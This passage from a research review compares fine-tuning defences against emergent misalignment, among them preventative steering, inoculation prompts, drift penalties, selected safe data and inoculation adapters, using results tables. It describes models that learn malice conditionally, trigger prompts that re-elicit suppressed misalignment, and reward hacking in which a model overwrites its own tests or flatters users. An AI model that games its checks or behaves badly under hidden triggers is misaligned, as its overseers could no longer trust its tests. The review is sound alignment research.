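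At lower strengths, steering reduced the loss, which was lowest at ε = 0.75 and stayed below the undefended level up to ε = 1. Training at ε = 1 reduced the final "evil" score from 91.7 to 63.3, so explaining away could account for some of the protection. But the score kept falling at higher strengths, where the loss before training was above the undefended level. It was 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9.

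The cosine changed sign between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.75, next to the loss minimum, as the derivation predicts. With the "evil" prompts also present, the minimum moved to ε = 0.25, which would make sense if the prompts had already supplied part of the malice. Across 44 combinations of vectors, data and prompts, the cosine changed sign within 0.41 of the loss minimum, with a median gap of 0.18. The gap exists because the averaged cosine weights every answer token equally, while tokens with large gradients have more influence on the loss. The chain rule guarantees the underlying relationship, so the agreement mainly confirms that the measurements are sound.

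A narrower version of explaining away could still be correct. A vector might make the malicious words more predictable but disrupt the rest of the sentence. The average wouldn't show this because it covers every token of an answer, including words like "the", and Grant and colleagues didn't measure the malicious words separately.

Wichers and colleagues sketch a model for prompts that is much like the one-number illustration. Training moves the trait towards a level set by the data, whatever the prompt, and the resulting change may carry over only partly to other contexts. In an online discussion of their work, someone apparently involved in the project argues that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen the bad persona. Grant and colleagues' measurement on malicious data doesn't clearly support such an overshoot, since the signal with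 prompts was still slightly positive at the start. On Llama-3.1-8B it was slightly negative, so whether the prompt overshoots may depend on the language model.

The loss may also explain why prompts have so little effect on a model that is already malicious. On the moderately malicious data, the average cosine was 0.0141 for the original model and −0.0039 for the model trained on those data. The trained model could already predict the answers well, so a prompt had little loss left to reduce. Steering creates its own signal by overshooting, and in the trained model the signal under steering was about three times as strong as under the most suppressive single prompt.

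Prompts and vectors can both protect a model while changing the gradient differently. Grant and colleagues computed the average shift in activations that the "evil" prompts caused at each layer, then trained a model with those shifts added as vectors. Its final "evil" score was 13.0, compared with 31.6 for the model trained with the prompts themselves. But the gradient with the vectors was less similar to the gradient with the prompts (average cosine 0.428) than the gradient with no defence was (0.665). Adding the full shift at every layer may have compounded its effect, so a more careful imitation of the prompts might match their gradient more closely.

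### Whether the model ties the trait to the vector

The comparison of one prompt with several suggested that a model can learn a trait conditionally, by tying it to a sentence that appears in every training example. In principle, the model could also tie the trait to a vector that the developer adds to every activation. Removing the vector would then hide the trait but leave it in the model.

In Grant and colleagues' experiments, adding random or sycophancy vectors left nearly all of the malice, although the model could have used either kind as a cue. If a constant cue were all that mattered, any distinctive vector should have protected the model, so these results rule out the simplest conditional explanation for steering in their setup.

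Steering also reduces malice that the model had before the defence. This is difficult to explain if the vector only acts as a cue, because being able to link further malice to the vector gives the model no obvious reason to become less malicious without it.

The evidence for prompts is mixed. Prompts containing random facts hardly helped in Grant and colleagues' experiments. But Riché and Warncke taught models pairs of styles, such as answering in French and being playful, and found that irrelevant prompts strongly suppressed some traits. Irrelevant prompts also moderately reduced emergent misalignment from bad medical advice and insecure code, but they did not suppress Spanish or capital letters on maths problems. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be noise.

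A prompt may also block learning by asking for exactly what the training answers do, such as giving harmful medical advice. The model may then already fit the answers so well that it learns almost nothing. This would look like successful inoculation, but it would suppress wanted traits too.

Riché and Warncke think that inoculation, when it works well, is mostly a targeted kind of conditional learning. On their view, the prompt brings out the unwanted trait, and the model quickly learns to treat the prompt as a cue for it. Because the prompt already accounts for the trait, there is then little pressure to learn it more generally. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation.

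But the cue can't explain all of the protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that some protection against emergent misalignment remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the model had learned to be misaligned only when it saw the prompt, including the prompt at test time should have brought the misalignment back in full.

The length of training also matters. Grant and colleagues trained models on malicious answers in capital letters with the three "evil" prompts. The models learned only 9% as much capitalisation as an undefended model after one pass, but 51% as much after three. With one of the sycophancy prompts, malice rose from 6% of the undefended level to 55%. A prompt that seems to block a trait early in training may therefore have mostly delayed it.

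Changing the system prompt at test time provides direct evidence of conditional learning. Switching from the training system prompt to Qwen's default removed most of the malice that remained after steering or inoculation. It also lowered the average score after training with sycophancy prompts by 51.1 points. The score after training with a random vector fell by only 5.3 points, about as much as the undefended model's.

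The remaining malice in the defended models evidently depended on the training context. But the comparison with the undefended model may exaggerate the difference, because a model scoring above 90 could become somewhat less malicious without its score changing much. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) both found that other contexts can also bring a trait back after inoculation.

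### Predicting protection before training

A developer can compute the gradient cosine on a few hundred examples before fine-tuning. To see whether the cosine predicts protection, Grant and colleagues tested the "evil" and sycophancy vectors against each other's traits. At ε = 5, the "evil" vector produced strongly negative cosines along both axes, reaching −0.037 or lower at some layers. The sycophancy vector also produced strongly negative cosines along its own axis, but its cosine with the "evil" vector at layer 20 was positive (0.007). The "evil" vector should therefore protect against both traits, and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

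| Training data | Vector | Score with no vector | ε = 1.5 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | "Evil" | 91.7 | 44.5 | not reported |
| Malicious | Sycophancy | 91.7 | 87.1 | 81.4 |
| Sycophantic | Sycophancy | 94.1 | 56.2 | not reported |
| Sycophantic | "Evil" | 94.1 | 80.6 | 59.2 |

The effect was asymmetric, as predicted. The "evil" vector at a strength of 5 reduced sycophancy about as much as the sycophancy vector did at 1.5. The two vectors had similar lengths at layer 20, so vector length doesn't explain the difference.

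The prediction also held for Qwen3-4B, which wasn't used to develop the method. For this model, the gradient was averaged over tokens before taking the cosine, so the values aren't comparable with the earlier ones. For pirate speech, steering at ε = 3 changed the cosine from 0.1947 to −0.1406, and training with the vector reduced the score from 95.2 to 2.5. For hallucination, the cosine was already negative without steering, so there was no push towards the trait to reverse, and steering barely helped.

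The exceptions are substantial:

- For hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine changed from positive to negative as it should, but steering barely reduced the trait.
- For sycophancy on the same model, the cosine was slightly negative before steering, at −0.0013, and steering still protected the model.
- For Spanish, the cosine at ε = 2 was slightly positive, at 0.0015, yet steering blocked the trait completely. The cosine was clearly negative at ε = 1.5 and ε = 3, so the tested strength happened to fall in a narrow range where the measurement fails.

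The size of the cosine is also a poor guide to how well the model will be protected. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering brought the cosine to −0.0646 and a single prompt only to −0.0063, yet the prompt protected the model much better. The cosine doesn't reliably identify the best prompt either. Across nine sycophancy prompts, more negative cosines tended to go with lower final scores (a rank correlation of 0.65), but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Across 18 runs that retrained already malicious models with single prompts, the cosine was almost unrelated to how much the score fell.

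The cosine is therefore most useful for screening vectors before a short test run. A developer should compute it at several strengths, since checking only one would have wrongly rejected the Spanish vector. If the signal starts positive and never turns negative, the vector probably isn't worth a full training run. If it does turn negative, the developer still needs to train a model and rate its answers.

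## How the methods compare in controlled tests

Most experiments test only one or two of these methods, and each uses its own data, models and judge, so scores aren't comparable across papers. Two studies from 2026 each ran several methods under the same conditions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, penalties for drifting from the original model, and safe examples mixed into the harmful data. Riché and colleagues compared steering, prompting, concept ablation and a drift penalty with their own method, inoculation adapters. A different method did best in each study, partly because the studies define success differently.

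### What a fair test measures

A developer can prevent emergent misalignment completely by setting the learning rate to zero. The weights then never change, so the model learns nothing bad, but it doesn't learn anything else either. Riché and colleagues use this example to explain why a test has to measure more than suppression. Their own test also measures how much of a wanted trait the model learns, and it puts both traits on a common scale:

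wanted = (W − W₀) / (W_clean − W₀)

unwanted = (U − U₀) / (U_harmful − U₀)

W and U are the ratings of the wanted and unwanted traits after training with a defence, and W₀ and U₀ are the original model's ratings. W_clean is the wanted trait's rating in a model trained on data that show only that trait. U_harmful is the unwanted trait's rating in a model trained without a defence on data that show both traits. The researchers limit both results to between 0 and 1. To choose between versions of a method, they subtract the unwanted result from the wanted one.

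Training with a learning rate of zero teaches neither trait, so it scores 0 − 0 = 0. Undefended training that teaches both traits fully also scores 1 − 1 = 0. A defence that keeps 80% of the wanted trait and lets through 30% of the unwanted one scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The wanted trait also has to be one that should generalise, as with the French examples discussed earlier.

Coherence should be measured separately from misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if the judge rates it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so incoherent answers lower the misalignment rate. When they trained a model on insecure code with weak steering (a strength of 1), 0.72% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, but 55% were incoherent. Without a defence, 4.01% were misaligned and 19% were incoherent.

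A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would probably apply a defence to every job, including harmless ones, so the test should also include ordinary tasks. It should also include prompts that resemble the training data, because a model can behave badly on these even when it behaves well on the standard questions.

### Four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each training run used 5,400 examples from one dataset. The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training subject, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers. For steering, they added an "evil" vector at a strength of 5.

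The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the 7B model. "Narrow" means answers to held-out questions from the dataset's own subject.

| Dataset | General, no defence | General, steering | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.08 | 51.60 | 51.28 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 1.00 | 22.73 | 3.93 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 0.17 | 51.73 | 29.67 |
| Security | 26.25 | 1.75 | 16.83 | 6.17 |

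Steering removed 93% to 99% of the general misalignment. It also removed much of the narrow behaviour, except on code. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because they want the model to learn the narrow behaviour without the general misalignment. But bad legal advice is itself somewhat malicious, so a defence against malice should probably suppress some of it. Insecure code seems less related to the "evil" direction, which may be why the model could still learn it.

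No single steering strength worked well on every dataset, though a lower strength would have preserved more of the narrow behaviour in some cases. On the medical data, a strength of 1 reduced general misalignment from 19.75% to 2.50% and left the narrow rate at 52.57%, about the same as without a defence. But on the legal data, the same strength left general misalignment at 9.46% and cut the narrow rate to 13.67%.

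The vector's sign matters as much as its strength. In a result cited by Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model away from the misaligned direction during fine-tuning. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. They trained only one model per condition, but the result fits the explanation that the model compensates for whatever the developer adds.

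### Drift penalties and mixed-in safe data

A drift penalty doesn't need a concept axis. It discourages any change from the original model, good or bad. Kaczér and colleagues tested two versions. One adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities to the loss:

L_total = L + λ · KL(new model, original model)

If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The divergence is zero if the probabilities match. The other version, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.

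Mixing in safe data leaves the loss alone and changes the examples instead. The simple version adds randomly chosen harmless conversations. Kaczér and colleagues also developed a way to choose the most useful ones, which compares how well aligned and misaligned models predict each answer:

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

If an aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and misaligned models average 1.6, the answer's score is about 0.6. Becoming misaligned would make that answer harder to predict, so training on it pushes against misalignment. An answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.1 scores about 0.1 and is less useful. The average covers several misaligned models, none of them trained on the dataset being defended against.

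Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Training on so many refusals made general answers less coherent, so the final version drops answers with words like "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

The next table shows results averaged over the four datasets. All values are percentages of answers, and both kinds of safe data added 5% to the training set.

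| Defence | General misalignment, 7B | Narrow misalignment, 7B | Incoherent general answers, 7B | General misalignment, 32B | Narrow misalignment, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| Steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | not reported | not reported |
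| Random safe data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Selected safe data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected safe data work best overall, which is a fair reading of the 7B results. The selected examples removed almost as much general misalignment as steering did and preserved all of the narrow behaviour. The model gave more incoherent answers than with steering, but fewer than with undefended training. Selection mattered more with larger amounts of data. At 20% extra data, 30% of general answers were incoherent with random examples, compared with 13% with selected ones.

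The 32B results are less one-sided. General misalignment was about eight times as high with 5% selected data as with steering, but steering removed more than two thirds of the narrow behaviour. Adding 50% selected data reduced general misalignment to 0.3% and kept the narrow rate at 41.3%. Both results are better than steering's, but they require about 50% more training compute. The inoculation prompt was also much more effective on the larger model.

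LDIFS had little effect at any of the strengths the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 1. The penalty may have been too weak, but they didn't test higher values.

Each score comes from a single training run, so small gaps between methods could be noise. The researchers re-rated some answers with GPT-4o, which changed the absolute scores but not the ranking of the methods.

### Learning ordinary tasks

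Two harmless tasks test whether the defences get in the way of learning something new. Kaczér and colleagues made up the first one, which changes the meaning of arithmetic symbols. If "+" means multiply and "×" means add, then (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. The second task is answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that training data rarely include. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers:

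| Defence | Ordinary arithmetic | "+" and "×" swapped | All four symbols changed | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| None | 37.0 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| Steering | 36.8 | 34.9 | 39.2 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 35.9 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Selected safe data | 37.1 | 36.1 | 38.5 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the changed arithmetic symbols at all, but it didn't interfere with learning Faroese. The changed symbols contradict what the model already knows, and the penalty keeps the model close to its old answers. Faroese seems to require new knowledge without contradicting much of the old. A general drift penalty is therefore risky when a developer wants to change a model's existing behavior.

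Steering with an "evil" vector didn't harm either task, and it improved the Faroese score. Kaczér and colleagues repeated this experiment with five training runs per condition. The average score rose from 40.7% without steering to 45.1% at a strength of 2 and 48.9% at a strength of 5, with little variation between runs. They don't know why, but suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting. They didn't test a random vector, so it's unclear whether the improvement depends on the vector's "evil" content.

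### Reinforcement learning

The picture changes when the model has to write its own training answers. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 school maths problems with GRPO, which reinforces the answers that score above the average for their group. GPT-4.1-mini rewarded correct answers and the right format. The researchers trained three models per condition and tested them on held-out problems:

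| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33% |
| GRPO | 90.66% |
| GRPO with steering, strength 1 | 66.00% |
| GRPO with steering, strength 5 | 38.33% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompt | 91.00% |
| GRPO with KL penalty (0.1) | 87.66% |
| GRPO with 5% safe data | 91.30% |
| GRPO with 20% safe data | 93.66% |

Steering at a strength of 1 cancelled the whole benefit of training, and at a strength of 5 it left the model much worse than before training. The steered results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about ten points, but they were still far below the others.

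A steering vector can't spoil the training answers in supervised fine-tuning, because they are written beforehand, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers with the vector applied. If the vector makes the model bad at maths, few answers earn a reward, and training has few correct answers to reinforce. Kaczér and colleagues saw the reward collapse during steered training, and the model failed to produce correct answers. The inoculation prompt also told the model to be evil, but the model could apparently follow that instruction and still solve maths problems.

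This experiment measures only the downside of steering, because the maths problems gave the model nothing bad to learn. The researchers used one small model and didn't try strengths below 1. A developer might avoid the problem by generating the answers without the vector and adding it only when computing the update. Riché and colleagues describe a prompt-based version of this, called recontextualization, in which the model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a prompt that encourages it. Neither study tested the vector version.

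The evidence for prompting is stronger in this setting. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. But a prompt that permits cheating can make the model try cheating more often during exploration.

Newer work tests defences on tasks where the model can cheat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares three kinds of remedy, including a penalty for answers in which cheating is detected, in two such environments for Qwen3-4B. In one, the model can overwrite the tests that check its code, and in the other, it gets part of its reward for flattering users in medical conversations.

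*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports a more encouraging result for drift penalties. It applies the KL penalty only to the prompt tokens, which restricts how the model interprets the task but leaves it free to change its answers. Across three tasks, the model cheated less than 3% of the time, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and its accuracy stayed the same or improved. Because the model can still change its answers, this penalty might avoid the problem that the ordinary KL penalty had with altered arithmetic, though that would need testing.

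The same paper reports that steering the prompt's activations gave a better trade-off between cheating and accuracy than steering the answer's. This fits the idea that a vector does most damage while the model is writing, but it doesn't establish that preventative steering would work if developers confined it to the prompt. *VSPO* (2026) builds steering into GRPO so that the answers vary along a chosen direction and training can shape the model's behaviour. It is designed to control behaviour in general, so it isn't a direct test of protection from a harmful reward.

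### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replace the vector or prompt with a second low-rank adapter, which supplies the unwanted trait during training:

1. Train an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it to the original model and freeze its weights.
3. Add a new adapter for the task, and train only this one on the real data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
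4. Remove the frozen adapter and keep the task adapter.

The model trains with the weights W + s·B₁A₁ + s·B₂A₂, where W is an original weight matrix, B₁A₁ is the frozen adapter, and only B₂ and A₂ can change. The frozen adapter is removed after training, so users get W + s·B₂A₂. Preventative steering uses the same idea, but its steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount. The frozen adapter's contribution depends on the text, so it can supply a more complicated trait.

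The plain version is indiscriminate, since it applies the unwanted trait at full strength to every token. Two variants add gates, which are small trainable functions that look at each token's activation x and produce numbers g between 0 and 1. The gated adapter contributes

B₁(g ⊙ A₁x)

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The gates start at 0.5 and learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that they can settle before the task adapter has learned much. The complementary version also multiplies the task adapter's entries by 1 − g. When a gate is at 0.8, the frozen adapter works at 80% and the task adapter at 20%, so the task adapter should learn less from tokens that show the unwanted trait. The developer removes the gates along with the frozen adapter.

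The frozen adapter's effect depends on what it was trained on. Riché and colleagues found that a random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as no defence. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted trait in several tests, but less than the matching adapter did, and it also reduced the wanted trait. The researchers suspect that the model had partly tied both traits to the adapter's presence. In most tests, the matching adapter also lowered the loss at the start of training, as the explaining-away account predicts.

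In six tests, adapters trained on questions from outside the task suppressed the trait about as well as adapters trained on the task's own questions, so a developer could build one adapter for a trait such as malice and reuse it across tasks.

### Nine pairs of traits

The comparison covers nine set-ups and five model families, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each set-up pairs a wanted trait with an unwanted one. For example, a Qwen2.5-7B model learned from dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned from bad medical advice that cited academic sources. Another set-up paired capital letters with sycophancy, and in another the model was meant to learn to state its confidence without learning a poetic style.

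On average across the nine set-ups, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but preserved less of the wanted trait than steering or prompting did. The gated version preserved about as much of the wanted trait as steering and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The complementary version preserved about as much as training without any defence and suppressed roughly as much as steering.

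Steering and prompting gave the best trade-offs among the older methods. Concept ablation did worse, though Riché and colleagues tested their own adaptation of it, which takes its directions from the inoculation adapter. The KL penalty did worst overall, even though they chose the best of three penalty strengths for each set-up after seeing the results.

These averages are very uncertain. Results differed a lot between set-ups, and the researchers say the confidence intervals are too wide for firm conclusions about other cases. In the French set-up, for example, the plain and gated adapters reduced misalignment more than prompting did and kept a similar amount of French. The methods might well rank differently for another pair of traits.

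The selection procedure should have favoured the older methods. In the four set-ups with emergent misalignment, the researchers tried three versions of prompting and three of steering and reported the best one, but they trained only one plain inoculation adapter per set-up and reported its result. This makes the comparison more convincing, since researchers often tune their own method harder than its competitors. Coherence doesn't explain the result either, because the plain and gated adapters gave answers about as coherent as those of a model trained on clean data, or more so.

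### Traits that no prompt can bring out

An inoculation prompt works only if the model can do what the prompt asks. Three of the nine set-ups test cases where the model can't.

In the first test, the unwanted trait was a new skill, writing in a cipher. The cipher moves the first letter of a word 7 places along the alphabet, the second letter 8 places, and so on, so "chat" becomes "jpjd". A Llama model was trained on French text in this cipher, with no ordinary French in the training data. The wanted trait was writing in French, with or without the cipher. All three kinds of adapter let the model learn some French without reliably learning the cipher. Prompting did not block the cipher.

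The second set-up paired hate speech with capital letters. The safety-trained model refused to produce hate speech under the prompt, so the prompt couldn't supply the trait, and the model learned it from the data. The third used a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had no instruction training and didn't reliably follow prompts, and only the adapters partly reduced its sycophancy.

Steering did well on the cipher and hate speech but not on the model without instruction training. The usual filter rejected every pair of answers, so Riché and colleagues had to compute the vectors from the pairs with the largest difference in the trait, however small. Grant and colleagues had a similar problem with refusals from Qwen3-4B. Preventative steering therefore seems to depend on the model producing at least some of the unwanted behaviour, whereas an adapter only needs examples to train on.

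### Unintended triggers

A defended model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. *Conditional misalignment* found this in models defended with safe data, the method that did best for Kaczér and colleagues. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the same questions mentioned the sea or fishing, up to 8.7% of its answers to the three questions the paper highlights were misaligned, and the misaligned answers weren't about recipes.

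The effect was larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. With a system prompt to format answers like code, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and reached 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code didn't remove the problem.

These experiments weaken the case for mixed-in data, but they don't directly test the winning method, because their safe examples weren't selected to counteract misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues didn't look for triggers. They also score a model higher for keeping its narrow bad behaviour, so they want some dependence on the subject. A cue from the subject would be worrying if it brought out harmful behaviour that the training data never contained.

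Inoculation prompts can create triggers too. A sentence with a similar form, even one that is harmless or says the opposite of the original prompt, can bring the trait back. *Conditional misalignment* found fewer of these failures when the model trained on its own answers or on answers with reasoning, but they didn't disappear. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* found the same problem when the prompt used an invented word instead of an ordinary description. Negating the prompt often still brought out misalignment, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

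To compare triggers fairly, one has to subtract the effect a prompt has on the original model. Riché and colleagues define a trigger's strength as

[U(prompt, trained) − U(neutral, trained)] − [U(prompt, original) − U(neutral, original)]

where U is the rate of the unwanted trait. If a prompt raises the rate from 2% to 20% in the trained model and from 1% to 4% in the original, its strength is 18 − 3 = 15 points.

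The researchers tested three set-ups with prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. None of these prompts asked for the unwanted trait, but all four kinds brought it out after inoculation prompting. The researchers saw no new triggers after training with the plain inoculation adapter, weak ones in one set-up with the gated version, and clear ones in two set-ups with the complementary version. The gates that preserve more of the wanted trait therefore protect less well against new triggers than the plain adapter does.

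The researchers also had another language model search for harmful triggers in two of the set-ups. The prompts it found didn't significantly raise misalignment in models trained with the plain or gated adapters. A search like this can miss triggers, and the researchers call the result weak evidence. A prompt that openly asked for the unwanted trait could still bring it out after every method, though less so after training on clean data.

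A developer may be able to guess which prompts will bring back a suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's activations under different prompts, just before it answers. Prompts that brought back more of the behaviour produced activations closer to those under the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted how strongly a prompt would bring the behaviour back better than similarity between the texts did. The developer could rank many ordinary prompts by activation similarity and test the closest ones first.

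### Comparing the two studies

The two studies agree that preventative steering is one of the stronger older methods, and that none of the methods is best on every measure. In both, the KL penalty costs too much of what the developer wants the model to learn. Beyond that, their designs differ enough that their rankings can't be merged:

| | Kaczér and colleagues | Riché and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
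| Behaviour the model should learn | The narrow bad behaviour, and separate harmless tasks | A harmless trait in the same answers as the bad one |
| Data for the KL penalty | The training data | Neutral instructions and answers |
| Inoculation prompt | One general prompt | One prompt, or the best of three |
| Steering strength | 5 | 5 |
| Methods only this study tests | Mixed-in safe data, LDIFS | Concept ablation, inoculation adapters |
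| Models | Qwen2.5, 3 to 32 billion parameters | Five families, 7 to 70 billion parameters |

The two studies apply the KL penalty to different data. Kaczér and colleagues penalise changes to the answers the model is supposed to learn, which explains the loss of narrow behaviour. Riché and colleagues penalise changes on unrelated conversations, so the model can learn the training answers but has trouble applying the wanted trait elsewhere.

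Each study also ranks its own method first, and nobody seems to have compared the two methods. The existing results don't show, for example, how well selected safe data would work in the French set-up. Safe answers in English could teach the model not to speak French, or they might remove the recklessness and leave the French mostly intact.

Neither study repeated its main runs often enough to show how much the results depend on chance. Riché and colleagues used the same default random seed throughout, and their confidence intervals come from resampling answers or set-ups rather than from retraining the models. Both studies used low-rank adapters, so full fine-tuning could give different results.

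They also leave out how well the model refuses harmful requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* measured this with three benchmarks and found that the effect of steering sometimes depended on which one was used. On Qwen2.5-14B, steering with a sycophancy vector raised compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, lowered the score for harmful answers from 67% to 61% on another, and made no overall difference on the third.

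There is little evidence about the largest models. The experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cover mixed-in data and inoculation prompts, which a developer can use without access to a model's activations. Steering, ablation and inoculation adapters require changing the model's internals during training, so outside researchers can test them only on models with open weights.
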